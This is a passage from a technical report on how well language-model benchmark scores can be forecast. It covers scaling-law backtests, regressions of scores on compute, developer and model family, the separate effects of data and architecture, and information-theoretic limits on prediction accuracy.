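A forecaster has to choose a curve before seeing the result. Choosing the better curve for each benchmark would have given an average error of 1.5 points, and choosing the worse one would have given 3.1. A closer fit to the smaller models was a poor guide to which curve would predict better. In a separate comparison, averaged over benchmarks, the broken power law had the higher R² on the fitting data (0.993 against 0.986) but the larger error on the held-out runs (2.0 points against 1.5).

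The researchers also extended the simple formula to cover different numbers of training tokens per parameter as well as different amounts of compute, and its average error on held-out runs was 1.8 points. A version for repeated attempts at HumanEval problems had an average error of 2.8 points.

The researchers fitted the power law only to runs that scored at least 5 points above guessing, because lower scores were too noisy. They also found that extrapolation became reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differed by benchmark. When they trained another set of models on C4, a collection of web text, a curve of the same shape still fitted eight benchmarks well, but scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance. A forecast for mathematics made from the first data mixture would therefore have been useless for the models trained on C4.

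The largest run used about 3.8 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 1/170 of the compute used to train Llama-3-70B. The study also covers only pretrained models, before instruction tuning and other later stages that can change scores. It is strong evidence that a developer can predict the scores of a run of the same kind and similar scale, but it doesn't show whether forecasts would be as accurate for a frontier model in its released form.

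OpenAI extrapolated over a much larger range of compute for GPT-4. According to the Apple study, OpenAI extrapolated the average logarithm of the pass rate on HumanEval from models with a thousand times less compute. The aggregate trend was smooth, but some individual problems did not improve steadily with scale.

### What the 39% figure measures

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, the 2024 study that found a smooth curve for the average over a collection of tests. Taken one at a time, only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) improved smoothly and predictably. On the other 28, scores either got worse with scale, changed direction, rose abruptly, were very noisy or showed no trend.

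To count as predictable, a task's scores had to lie close to a straight line after a transformation of the loss. One version is

y = a × e^(cx) + b

where y is the score, x is the loss on a chosen validation text, and a, b and c are fitted constants. Lourie and colleagues give no numerical cut-off for how close is close enough, so another researcher could reasonably arrive at a different percentage.

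They also didn't test whether a curve fitted to smaller models predicts the results of larger ones. The 39% is the share of tasks whose existing results fit one family of curves well. It isn't a success rate in forecasting, though it can be mistaken for one. Patel and colleagues, for instance, cite the study as finding that only a minority of such laws extrapolate reliably. The study also counts an abrupt rise as irregular even when an S-curve describes it well. Epoch AI and Bhagia and colleagues both used S-curves in their forecasts, and counting tasks that fit them as predictable would raise the share.

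The finding still shows how much the apparent trend depends on choices a forecaster may not think about, such as the text used to measure loss. On HellaSwag, models trained on C4 and models trained on RedPajama, another large text collection, followed the same curve when Lourie and colleagues measured loss on C4. When they measured it on code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models appeared much better at the same loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the RedPajama models looked better when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models looked better when it was measured on code.

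A plausible reason is that a model trained mostly on web pages can read English well and still be poor at predicting code. If so, its loss on code understates its ability on an English test. This problem arises when comparing models trained on different data and is less serious for a developer who keeps the data fixed. Measuring something closer to the task may also help. Patel and colleagues applied their proxy metrics to small models to rank 25 training datasets for a 1-billion-parameter model. The rankings were as good as those from direct benchmark testing and took about 1/10,000 of the compute, though this too was only a ranking.

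The way a researcher sets up the test can matter just as much. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that also appear in a second study, using 200 checkpoints from models with 20 million to 1 billion parameters. They highlight three tasks on which the trend differed between the studies:

- On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in the first study but followed a clean curve in the second. The two versions had different numbers of answer choices.
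- On BoolQ, the second study showed no trend, apparently because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. The trend was clearer in the first study, which covered a wider range.
- On MMLU, scores improved in both, but the shape of the curve and the amount of noise were very different.

The prompts, the number of worked examples and the architectures also differed, so the comparison can't isolate a single cause. Lourie and colleagues left another task, SIQA, out of their analysis because the testing software had the wrong answers marked as correct. If they had missed this error, it might have looked like irregular scaling.

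Poor tuning may add to the irregularity. In 2026 work on small-scale experiments, Lourie and colleagues argue that scaling laws for benchmark scores inherit the tuning problems of scaling laws for loss. When they tried random hyperparameter settings, 7.9% came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss for a model with 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% for one with 134 million. Small models, which forecasters use to fit their curves, are therefore more likely to perform worse than they could.

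### Whether past progress on a task predicts the next step

*Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, a 2022 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, makes a more radical argument. It uses three models of increasing size and measures how much performance on each task improved from the smallest to the middle one. If some tasks are easier to improve on than others, those gains should predict the gains from the middle model to the largest.

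In DeepMind's and Google's models, earlier gains on a benchmark task did little to predict later gains on the same task. Gains up to DeepMind's 7-billion-parameter Gopher model had no correlation with gains from there to the 280-billion-parameter one, on either BIG-Bench or MMLU, and among the smallest Gopher models the correlation was negative. Gains up to the largest Gopher also didn't predict gains from Gopher to Chinchilla. For Google's PaLM, gains from 8 to 62 billion parameters and gains from 62 to 540 billion had an R² of 0.04, a correlation of about 0.2.

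Much of the debate in the comments was about regression to the mean. If the middle model scores too high on a task by chance, the first gain looks too large and the second too small, which lowers the correlation between them. Real differences between tasks raise the correlation, since a task that improves quickly in one step should improve quickly in the next.

A simple model shows how the two effects combine. Suppose that each task has its own true rate of improvement, the same in both steps, and that every score has an independent random error of the same size. Let k be the variance of the true rates across tasks divided by the variance of the error in a single score. The expected correlation is

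r = (k − 1)/(k + 2)

With no real differences between tasks, k is 0 and the correlation is −0.5. The correlation is 0 when the two variances are equal and +0.5 when k is 4.

The author thought this explanation unlikely because the two effects would have to cancel every time, and exact cancellation was unusual in simulations with 60 tasks. But the effects only need to cancel approximately. Any k between 0.5 and 1.75 gives an expected correlation between −0.2 and 0.2, and with about 60 tasks, chance alone can easily move the result by another 0.2. One commenter drew the opposite conclusion from the same data, arguing that a correlation near zero suggests past gains do contain some information, since pure noise would make it clearly negative.

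Noise that large is plausible because many of the tasks have few questions. According to another commenter, many MMLU subjects have only about 100 questions, and the MMLU paper advises against drawing conclusions from single subjects. Luck alone could shift a score of 50% on 100 questions by about 5 points. There is also less evidence than the number of tasks suggests, because all the points on each graph come from the same three models, so anything unusual about one model affects the whole graph.

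If performance on each task follows an S-curve, gains from successive increases in model size could be uncorrelated even without noise. One task can improve quickly in the first step and then level off, while another barely improves at first and then improves quickly. One commenter listed the ten possible paths through three stages (guessing, learning fast and levelling off) and worked out which kind of correlation each would produce. Only four produced a positive one. If tasks usually pass through the fast stage within a single large jump in model size, three of those four become rare and the overall correlation should be close to zero. Models closer together in size would then show a pattern that isn't visible in three widely spaced ones.

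Several people suggested that using percentages obscured the pattern, so the author repeated the Gopher analysis in logits and again found no correlation. Another commenter found a closer relationship using reductions in the logarithm of the error rate, especially among the smaller models, but wasn't sure whether it was noise.

The post makes a good case against predicting a single task's score by extending its last gain, but it doesn't show that aggregate scores are unpredictable. Suppose 60 tasks gain 15 points each on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and that a task's gain is unrelated to its previous gain or to the gains of other tasks. The correlation the post measures would then be zero, yet a forecast of 15 points for the average gain would typically be off by only 1.3 points. Epoch AI also argues that earlier analyses found no predictability because they covered too few models,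 and that a longer series shows a real but imperfect pattern.

### Recipe, aggregation and distance

The backtests of whole benchmarks are easier to compare side by side. The errors are averages, in percentage points.

| Backtest | What the models shared | What it predicted | Distance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | No common recipe | Aggregate scores | 10 times the compute | 6 |
| The Apple study | Architecture and data | Twelve separate benchmarks | Up to 6.7 times the compute | 2.0 |
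| Bhagia and colleagues | Architecture and data | Eight separate benchmarks | About 80 and 200 times the compute | 3.8 and 4.2 |
| Patel and colleagues | A single training run | Ten separate benchmarks | 18 times as many training steps | 2.4 |

The most likely explanation for the difference in errors is how tightly each study controlled the training recipe. When the data and architecture stay fixed, a model's position on the curve depends mainly on its scale. When they vary, they also raise or lower each model's score. Distance doesn't seem to be the main factor, because Bhagia and colleagues extrapolated the furthest, yet Epoch AI had the largest errors. Aggregation can't explain the difference either, because Epoch AI was predicting aggregate scores, which should be easier. The studies used different tests and models, so we can't tell from the table how much of the gap comes from the recipe.

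Other work also suggests that keeping the data fixed is important. Lourie and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that models trained on the same data have the same capabilities at the same pretraining loss, even when their size, architecture and hyperparameters differ. This is consistent with the reversals between C4 and RedPajama, where the data changed.

Averaging across tasks explains how the same 46 tasks could produce a smooth average even though most of the individual curves were irregular. It also explains how progress on single tasks could look random in the LessWrong analysis while Epoch AI forecast overall scores fairly well. Epoch AI's errors grew as its forecasts extrapolated further, so distance matters within a given method, but comparing distances across studies also requires considering the training recipe and what was being forecast.

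Some of the conflict remains, because the Apple researchers got average errors below 6 points on all twelve of their benchmarks, whereas Lourie and colleagues found irregular behaviour in most of their 46 tasks. Part of the difference may come from the choice of tests, since the Apple researchers used well-known benchmarks and warn that scores on composite tasks can rise in steps or even fall. But two well-known benchmarks, CommonsenseQA and BoolQ, each looked irregular in one of the set-ups that Lourie and colleagues compared, even though Bhagia and colleagues predicted the 7-billion-parameter model's scores on both to within 5% of their true values. A forecaster with a new benchmark would have to test smaller models under exactly the conditions planned for the large one to find out which kind of behaviour to expect.

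## How much compute, data and architecture explain across developers

Compute predicts scores less well across models from different developers, because an outsider can't hold the training recipe fixed. In a regression on 809 models, training compute accounts for about a third of the variation in MMLU-Pro scores. Almost half of the variation remains unexplained even when the regression also includes who made each model and when. The same study attributes 80 to 90% of frontier performance to compute. Both findings can be true because the first covers variation across all 809 models and the second covers only performance at the frontier.

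### A regression on 809 models

Mertens and colleagues collected the MMLU-Pro scores of models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and fitted this equation:

ln(y/(1−y)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + ε

Here y is the score corrected for guessing, β is the number of logits that a tenfold increase in compute adds, and ε is the residual. The period term is a constant for each of three stretches of nine to twelve months and captures improvements in method that all developers share. The developer term is a constant for each of ten major developers, such as Meta and OpenAI, and for groups of smaller ones.

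| Sample | Models | Logits per tenfold compute (β) | R² | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 809 | 0.79 | 0.53 | 47% |
| Major developers | 122 | 0.89 | 0.64 | 36% |
| Major developers, smaller half by compute | 61 | 1.10 | 0.68 | 32% |
| Major developers, larger half by compute | 61 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 39% |

Compute accounts for 32% of the variation across all models and 45% among the major developers. Mertens and colleagues attribute the higher figure to leaving out small developers, many of them non-profit, whose models vary for idiosyncratic reasons.

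For forecasting a frontier model, the slope matters more than the share of variation explained. Among the larger half of the major developers' models, a tenfold increase in compute adds only 0.47 logits, which would raise a score of 50% to 61%, compared with 69% using the slope for the full sample. Errors in the compute figures may partly explain the shallower slope, because some figures for large closed models are outsiders' estimates, and random errors in an input pull its estimated slope towards zero.

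### What a Shapley share measures

R² is the share of the variation in scores that all the terms in a regression explain together. Dividing that share among the terms is harder because they are correlated. If one developer trains larger models than another and also gets higher scores, the difference in scores could be attributed to either compute or the developer.

Suppose that compute alone gives an R² of 0.40, developer alone gives 0.25, and the two together give 0.50. If compute enters the regression first, it adds 0.40 and developer adds 0.10. If developer enters first, each adds 0.25. A term's Shapley share is the average R² it adds across all possible orders, so compute gets 0.325 and developer gets 0.175. The shares always add up to the total R². The regression on MMLU-Pro scores has three terms, so there are six orders to average.

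In this invented example, compute alone explains 40% of the variation, but its Shapley share is 32.5%. The real figure of 32% is also a Shapley share, not the R² of a forecast from compute alone, which may well be higher.

Depending on the sample, the developer explains 14 to 34% of the variation and shared progress explains 3 to 10%. The upper end of the developer range is doubtful. The paper's introduction gives only 14 to 18%, so the higher figures presumably come from the samples of 61 models, where labels can explain a lot by chance. The regression on the larger half has nine developer terms, and nine meaningless labels would on average explain 15% of the variation among 61 models.

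The unexplained share, 32 to 47%, limits how well these inputs can predict scores. Mertens and colleagues interpret it as technology specific to each model, such as fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, specialised set of examples). But it also includes errors in the measured scores and compute figures.

Many leaderboard entries are fine-tuned versions of the same model, so 770 of them come from only 211 base models. The sample of 809 models therefore provides less independent evidence than 809 separately pretrained models would. When a version has no token count of its own, Mertens and colleagues give it the count of its base model, so compute can't explain why two such versions of one base model score differently.

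### Differences in compute efficiency

An effect in logits can be converted into a compute factor, the amount by which a developer would have to multiply its compute to get the same gain:

factor = 10^(effect / β)

Shared progress between the first and last periods was worth 0.692 logits, and a tenfold increase in compute was worth 0.789 logits. A model from the last period therefore needed 7.5 times less compute to reach a given score (10^(0.692/0.789) = 7.5).

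Developers differ by more than that. Relative to small developers, the estimated compute-efficiency factor is 2.3 for DeepSeek and 60.5 for Microsoft. But some of the estimates are very imprecise. OpenAI's effect, for example, is 0.805 logits with a standard error of 0.692. Even if the slope were known exactly, a 95% interval for OpenAI's factor would run from about 0.2 to 550, so the data can't show whether OpenAI used compute more or less efficiently than a small developer.

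Individual models also differ widely in how efficiently they use compute. Among the ten major developers, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency gets 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th, after allowing for developer and period, a gap of about 1.3 logits. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, the gap is 186-fold. Knowing a model's developer therefore leaves a forecaster with a lot of uncertainty about how well it will do for its compute.

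### Why compute can explain a third of one thing and most of another

The 32% figure is about differences among all 809 models, while the claim that compute explains 80 to 90% of frontier performance is about the level the top models reached. Mertens and colleagues added up the regression's components for the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Compute made up 77% of the total for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5.

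Compute dominates this calculation because it grew so much. GPT-4.5 used nearly 5,000 times as much as Llama 2 70B, a far larger factor than the 7.5-fold gain from shared progress or the 41-fold gap between individual models. The score corrected for guessing rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, or about 2.5 logits. Compute contributed 2.9 logits, more than the whole rise, while shared progress added 0.7 and the change of developer 0.3. The remaining difference between the two models subtracted 1.3 logits, because GPT-4.5 did less well for its compute than Llama 2 70B had.

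The regression explains a large share of the score level, but its estimates for individual models can still be far off. It predicts about 15% for Llama 2 70B, half the actual score, and about 90% for GPT-4.5, around 5 points too high. Both models were in the data used to fit the regression, so a real forecast could easily have been worse.

The 77% and 88% also depend on an arbitrary starting point for measuring compute's contribution, because log compute has no natural zero. The published coefficients reproduce both percentages if that point is about 10¹⁸ FLOP. Starting at 10²¹ FLOP would give 62% and 84%. The change between the two models is a better guide because the starting point cancels out.

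That change still depends on an estimate of GPT-4.5's compute, about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, from LifeArchitect.ai, a website that estimates the size of closed models. OpenAI has not published the actual figure. If the estimate were three times too high, compute's contribution would fall by about 0.4 logits at the same slope. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 16 models with estimates from this source, which made DeepSeek V3 the top model. Compute remained the largest contributor, at 1.5 logits, but the published components for that comparison don't add up to the stated total, so an exact share would be unreliable.

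The sample also leaves out reasoning models, which do extended computation before answering, because the data don't include the amount of that computation. When the ten available reasoning models were added, frontier progress appeared less dependent on training compute, though compute remained the main driver. The 80 to 90% figure therefore describes non-reasoning models up to March 2025 and may not hold for later frontier models.

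### Families that convert compute at different rates

A model family is a set of models that one developer trains in a similar way at several sizes, such as Llama 2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. A model's family is a narrower label than its developer and captures more of what makes models differ. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used families to build scaling laws from existing models instead of training new ones.

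"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" analyses the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight benchmarks, looking for a few underlying abilities that could account for them. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that capture the most variation. The first combination, a weighted average of all the tests, captures nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together capture about 97%. The second emphasises mathematics and coding, and the third mainly programming.

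An observational scaling law links compute to abilities and abilities to scores:

S = θ × log(C) + ν

logit(score) = α + β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃

Each family has its own θ, the rate at which an ability S rises with compute, and its own starting level ν, so two models with equal compute can have different abilities. The second equation is the same for every family, so models with equal abilities should get the same score on a new test even if they come from different families.

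Within model families, the main ability rose linearly with log compute, with R² above 0.9. Most families have only three to five sizes, and a line fits so few points easily, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. Compute predicted ability much less well across families. To put models on a common scale, Ruan and colleagues express each model's ability as the training compute a Llama 2 model would need to match it. For example, a model trained with 10²³ FLOP that performed like a Llama 2 model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would be rated at 10²⁴ FLOP.

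In the main backtest, Ruan and colleagues fitted their scaling law to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B and predicted the results of 30 larger ones. On tasks that earlier researchers had called emergent, such as unscrambling words, predictions based on the models' abilities were much more accurate than predictions based on compute. The fitted curves they published in May 2024 extrapolated well to 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, when they checked them that September. On two collections of agentic tests, they accurately predicted GPT-4's results from those of weaker models.

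These successes use more information than compute, data and architecture, because the abilities come from benchmark scores. Like other forecasts of expensive tests from cheap ones, they require a trained model. A forecast made before training would have to derive the abilities from compute, which requires θ and ν for the model's family. Forecasters can get these values from earlier models in the same family, but a new family has no earlier models.

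### How much it helps to know the family

Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, included model family in a full statistical model and calculated prediction intervals. They used the scores of 285 language models from 170 families on twelve benchmarks. Each language model has four latent skills, which are inferred from its scores rather than observed directly. Four benchmarks anchor these skills: MATH for mathematics, IFEval for following instructions, HellaSwag for common sense and BIG-Bench Hard for logical and linguistic reasoning.

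A model's level on each skill is

skill = family level + b₁ log(N) + b₂ log(D) + b₃ log(N) log(D)

where N and D are again parameters and training tokens. Unlike in Ruan and colleagues' law, the slopes are the same for all families and only the starting level differs. A logistic curve with a floor for guessing turns the skills into an expected score, and the actual score varies around it according to a beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 100%.

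Two models trained with equal compute can have different strengths, depending on how the developer divided it between parameters and tokens. Mathematics performance rises more steeply with tokens (slope 0.77) than with parameters (0.43), while common sense performance rises more steeply with parameters (0.84) than with tokens (0.38). At about 1.6 × 10²² FLOP, the fitted model predicts the best mathematics performance with 180 million parameters and 15 trillion tokens, and the best common sense performance with 18 billion parameters and 150 billion tokens. Both allocations lie at the edge of the allowed range, so they show the direction of the effect and aren't practical recipes.

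Cai and colleagues also compared several simpler methods on about ten held-out models. The table gives mean absolute errors in percentage points.

| What the forecast uses | All twelve benchmarks | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 14.2 | 8.5 |
| Parameters and tokens | 11.0 | 7.6 |
| Compute and family | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| Parameters, tokens and family | 6.1 | 9.3 |
| Four latent skills | 7.1 | 9.9 |

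Knowing a model's family cuts the average error by two-thirds, far more than separating parameters from tokens does. Once the family is known, separating the two makes the forecast worse, probably because the more flexible curves fit noise. The latent-skill model is easier to interpret but less accurate than a simple curve with a constant for each family.

Knowing a model's family improves the forecast much more on some benchmarks than on others. It reduces the error by only 1.9 points on MMLU-Pro and not at all on MATH. Some of the largest gains are on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning about stories, where forecasts from compute alone were off by 23 and 26 points. Cai and colleagues note that scores on these two tests don't scale cleanly with model size. The large errors may therefore just reflect poor extrapolation, in which case the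 average gain exaggerates how much families differ.

A family constant also has to be estimated from other models in the family. According to the paper's appendix, the test models' families were left out of the fitting, which is hard to reconcile with methods that use a constant for each family. The safest reading is that 4.8 points is roughly what a forecaster could expect after seeing smaller models from the same family. The figure doesn't show how well a forecaster could predict the first model of a new family.

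### Why the prediction intervals stay wide

Nearly all of Cai and colleagues' 95% prediction intervals for the held-out models contained the true score. The intervals were widest for GPQA and MuSR.

To find the source of the intervals' width, they fixed the curve and each family's level at their average estimates and redrew the intervals using only the scatter of scores around the curve. The new intervals were almost as wide, so most of the width came from this scatter, which they call intrinsic uncertainty, and little came from uncertainty in the estimates.

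More models of the same kinds would therefore do little to narrow the intervals. Better inputs might do more, because the "intrinsic" scatter is only what remains after accounting for parameters, tokens and family. It includes measurement error and anything about training that those inputs omit. It also depends on the assumed noise model. When Cai and colleagues let the scatter vary with size and tokens, some intervals narrowed and others widened.

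The result applies to families whose smaller models are in the training data. In these data, the first model in a family is harder to predict than the next one. For a new family, the forecaster wouldn't know the starting level, and that uncertainty could make the interval much wider.

### Separating data from architecture

Models in a family usually share training data and architecture, so a family constant can't separate the effects of the two. The developer term in Mertens and colleagues' regression has the same problem, since it could reflect better data, better engineering or the use of a stronger model as a teacher. To separate the effects of data and architecture, researchers have to change one while holding the other fixed.

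Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, did this with more than 6,000 checkpoints. They compared a model's validation loss, measured on general text, with its test loss, measured on the correct answers to benchmark questions. The relation follows a shifted power law:

L_test = K × (L_val − E_val)^κ + E_test

E_val and E_test are the lowest losses that a model trained on the given data could reach, and K and κ are fitted constants. If changing an ingredient of training moves models to a new curve, that ingredient affects how general text-prediction ability carries over to the test. If models stay on the same curve, the ingredient can affect the test loss only through the validation loss.

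Changing the training data moved the curve substantially. Even removing duplicate documents from one collection, The Pile, shifted it slightly. Changing the architecture barely moved it, even though the comparison included Mamba, a state-space model that processes text quite differently from transformers such as Llama. The tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, usually had only a minor effect. Model size, the length of text the model could read at once and the optimiser settings had almost none.

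The table shows individual checkpoints after about 8 billion training tokens. The Llama model has 417 million parameters and the Mamba model 421 million, so each run used about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP by the usual estimate. Validation loss is averaged over five text collections and test loss over five benchmarks.

| Training data | Llama: validation | Llama: test | Mamba: validation | Mamba: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
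| FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 4.04 | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| The Pile (uncopyrighted part) | 3.41 | 4.68 | 3.41 | 4.70 |
| C4 | 3.58 | 4.78 | 3.61 | 4.75 |

Using different training data shifts the Llama model's test loss by up to 0.74, while switching to the Mamba architecture shifts it by at most 0.16. The 0.74 difference is between the Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4, which have the same average validation loss. The model trained on The Pile has a lower validation loss than either but does much worse on the benchmarks than the FineWeb-Edu model.

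Most of the gap between FineWeb-Edu and C4 comes from MMLU, where the loss is 2.24 for the FineWeb-Edu model and 5.33 for the C4 model. The C4 model is slightly better on HellaSwag. A forecaster therefore can't add data quality to the equation as a single number, because the best data for one test may not be the best for another. The size of the MMLU gap is uncertain, since a slightly smaller Llama model trained on FineWeb-Edu had an MMLU loss of 3.52. But FineWeb-Edu gave the lowest average test loss at both sizes and with both architectures.

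### Which input matters

These results simplify forecasting for a developer that keeps its data fixed. Architecture still matters for predicting loss, because a new architecture may reach a given loss with less compute. Once the loss is known, though, architecture should add little information about the benchmark score. Data affects both how quickly loss falls and how well a model with a given loss scores on a benchmark.

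The evidence for this is strongest for small models and for loss. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained models of around 400 million parameters and extended the comparison with published models. They didn't test whether accuracy matched, and it may not, because accuracy also depends on the probabilities a model gives to wrong answers. Some published models departed from the common curve even though their data and architecture matched. The likely cause is weight tying, in which a model uses the same parameters to read tokens and to predict them, but nobody has tested that explanation. In their 2026 method for small-scale experiments, Lourie and colleagues assume that equal loss means equal capability when the data is fixed, but they don't test this.

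Forecasting is harder for an outsider who knows only the number of training tokens. All three Llama models in the table have the same parameters, tokens, compute and architecture, so any forecast from those inputs would be identical for all three and leave the whole difference between them in the residual. Differences in data quality probably also account for some of the unexplained variation among the 809 models, but no regression described here includes a measure of data quality that could show how much.

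## The information-theoretic limit on a forecast

When models with identical known inputs get different scores, no method can predict all of those scores exactly from those inputs. Information theory measures the uncertainty that remains even in the best possible forecast.

### Entropy and mutual information

Call the score Y and the known inputs X. The entropy of the score, H(Y), is the uncertainty about it before the forecaster knows anything about the model:

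H(Y) = −Σ p(y) ln p(y)

The sum runs over all possible scores, and p(y) is the probability of score y. The result is in nats if the logarithm is natural and in bits if it is base 2, and one bit is about 0.69 nats.

Take an invented test with only four possible scores. Small models score 40% or 60%, large models score 90% or 99%, and all four scores are equally likely. Before the forecaster knows a model's size, the entropy is ln 4, or 1.39 nats (2 bits). Knowing the size leaves two equally likely scores, so the uncertainty falls to ln 2, or 0.69 nats (1 bit). This remaining uncertainty, averaged over the possible inputs, is the conditional entropy, H(Y|X). Mutual information is the difference between the two:

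I(Y;X) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

In the example, the mutual information between size and score is 1 bit. It would be zero if size and score were independent, and 2 bits if size determined the score exactly.

Forecasters usually treat real scores as continuous, which replaces the sum with an integral and gives the differential entropy, h(Y). Its value depends on the units and can be negative. For example, it is −0.55 nats for a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.139 logits, that of the residuals in the earlier nine-model fit. A single differential entropy is therefore hard to interpret on its own, but h(Y) − h(Y|X) is still the mutual information, which is never negative.

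### Why no method can beat the limit

Suppose a forecast gives a probability q(y|x) to every possible score. Its log loss is −ln q for the score that actually occurs, just as a language model's loss is the negative log probability of the true next token. Let p(y|x) be the true distribution of scores among models with inputs x. The expected log loss splits into two parts:

E[−ln q(Y|X)] = E[−ln p(Y|X)] + E[ln(p(Y|X)/q(Y|X))]

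The part that contains only p is the conditional entropy, H(Y|X). The other part is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the forecast is from the true distribution. It can't be negative. Since ln t ≤ t − 1 for any positive t,

E[ln(q/p)] ≤ E[q/p] − 1 ≤ 0

The last step holds because the average of q/p over the true distribution is the sum of the forecast's probabilities, which is at most 1. Reversing the sign gives E[ln(p/q)] ≥ 0, with equality only when the forecast matches the true distribution.

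The lowest possible expected loss is therefore H(Y|X). A forecaster who ignores the inputs can't do better than H(Y), so using them can cut the expected loss by at most H(Y) − H(Y|X), which is I(Y;X). Catt (2026), in *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction*, gives this proof for time series in general and credits the result to a 2004 climate paper by DelSole.

In the four-score example, a forecaster might know that a model is large but assign 75% probability to a score of 90% and 25% to a score of 99%. If the forecasts for small models are equally lopsided, the expected loss is 0.84 nats, compared with 1.39 for a forecast that ignores size and 0.69 for the best possible forecast based on size. Therefore, this forecaster achieves 0.55 nats of the possible 0.69-nat reduction in loss, or 79%.

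Each of the four sources of error adds to one of the two parts of the loss. Unexplained variation and measurement error give models with identical inputs different reported scores, so they add to H(Y|X). Uncertainty in the fitted curve and changes in the relation move the forecast away from the true distribution, so they add to the divergence. A better method or more past models can reduce only the divergence, while reducing H(Y|X) takes better inputs or more careful measurement.

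### Processing the inputs adds no information

Forecasters often process the inputs first, for example by combining parameters N and tokens D into compute, C = 6ND. Call the processed version T. Since T is calculated from X, it tells the forecaster nothing that X doesn't, and the information in X splits like this:

I(Y;X) = I(Y;T) + I(Y;X|T)

The last term is the information the original inputs add about the score once T is known. It can't be negative, so I(Y;T) can't exceed I(Y;X), which is the data processing inequality. The two are equal only if T keeps all the information the inputs contain about the score.

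A compute figure omits the split between parameters (N) and tokens (D), which Cai and colleagues found to matter for mathematics and common sense. A two-step forecast that first predicts loss from N and D and then predicts the score from that loss can't contain more information about the score than N and D do, though it may use that information better.

Combining inputs can still improve a forecast when data are scarce, because a forecast with fewer inputs has fewer constants to fit. This is probably why Cai and colleagues forecast known families better from compute than from separate parameter and token counts, even though the separate counts contain at least as much information.

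### The limit in squared error

Most studies report errors in points, not log loss. For a forecast f(X) that gives a single number, the expected squared error has its own lower limit:

E[(Y − f(X))²] ≥ exp(2h(Y|X)) / (2πe)

The proof takes three steps:

1. The best single-number forecast under squared error is the average score of models with the given inputs. Its expected squared error is the variance of scores among those models.
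2. Among all distributions with variance v, the normal distribution has the highest differential entropy, ½ ln(2πev). A distribution with entropy h must therefore have a variance of at least exp(2h)/(2πe).
3. This holds for each set of inputs. It also holds on average, because the average of an exponential is never less than the exponential of the average.

Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin (2026), in *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting*, apply this bound to stock returns. It holds with equality when the score and inputs are jointly Gaussian, meaning that every weighted sum of them has a normal distribution. The variance left after using the inputs is then 1 − R² times the original variance. Subtracting the two entropies gives

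I = −½ ln(1 − R²), or equivalently R² = 1 − exp(−2I)

The standard deviation falls by a factor of exp(−I), so each bit of information halves the spread of the residuals.

| R² | Nats | Bits | Residual spread as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 99.5% |
| 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 69% |
| 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.82 | 57% |
| 0.75 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 0.90 | 1.15 | 1.66 | 32% |
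| 0.99 | 2.30 | 3.32 | 10% |

Raising R² from 0.90 to 0.99 takes as much information as raising it from 0 to 0.90. For comparison, Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin note that forecasts of daily stock returns typically have an R² below 0.01.

### What a published regression implies

No known study computes this limit directly for AI benchmark scores. *Beyond Scaling*, by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, uses mutual information to predict how much factual knowledge a model will retain, but does not use it to find how accurate such a prediction could be.

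The nearest substitute is to convert the R² of a published fit. Mertens and colleagues' regression on MMLU-Pro scores leaves 47% of the variation unexplained across all 809 models. For the smaller half of the major developers' models, it leaves 32%. If the variables are jointly Gaussian on the logit scale, these shares correspond to

−½ ln 0.47 = 0.38 nats (0.54 bits)

−½ ln 0.32 = 0.57 nats (0.82 bits)

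Neither 0.54 nor 0.82 bits is enough to halve the spread, which takes one bit. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1 logit and average 50%. Without any inputs, a 95% prediction interval would run from 12% to 88%. With 0.54 bits, the interval around a forecast of 50% would run from 21% to 79%, and with 0.82 bits, from 25% to 75%.

The limit also applies to coarser forecasts. If a forecaster divides scores into ten equally likely bands and has 0.54 bits of information, Fano's inequality implies that they will name the wrong band at least 53% of the time. The actual error rate could be much higher.

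The figures of 0.38 and 0.57 nats only illustrate the limit. They come from the same models that Mertens and colleagues used to fit the regression, and because of several problems they are not proven upper bounds.

Somebody forecasting next year's model can't know how far the constant for its release period will rise. Some of what the developer constants explain is also due to chance. Both problems make the inputs look more informative than they would be in a real forecast.

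But a poor regression can also understate the information in its inputs. This one uses a single slope for all models in a sample, although the slope is much shallower among the major developers' larger models. A curve that allowed the slope to change might predict better from the same inputs. The variables also can't be exactly jointly Gaussian, because developer and period are labels. These problems bias the converted figures in different directions, and nobody has measured by how much, so the true limit could be above or below those figures.

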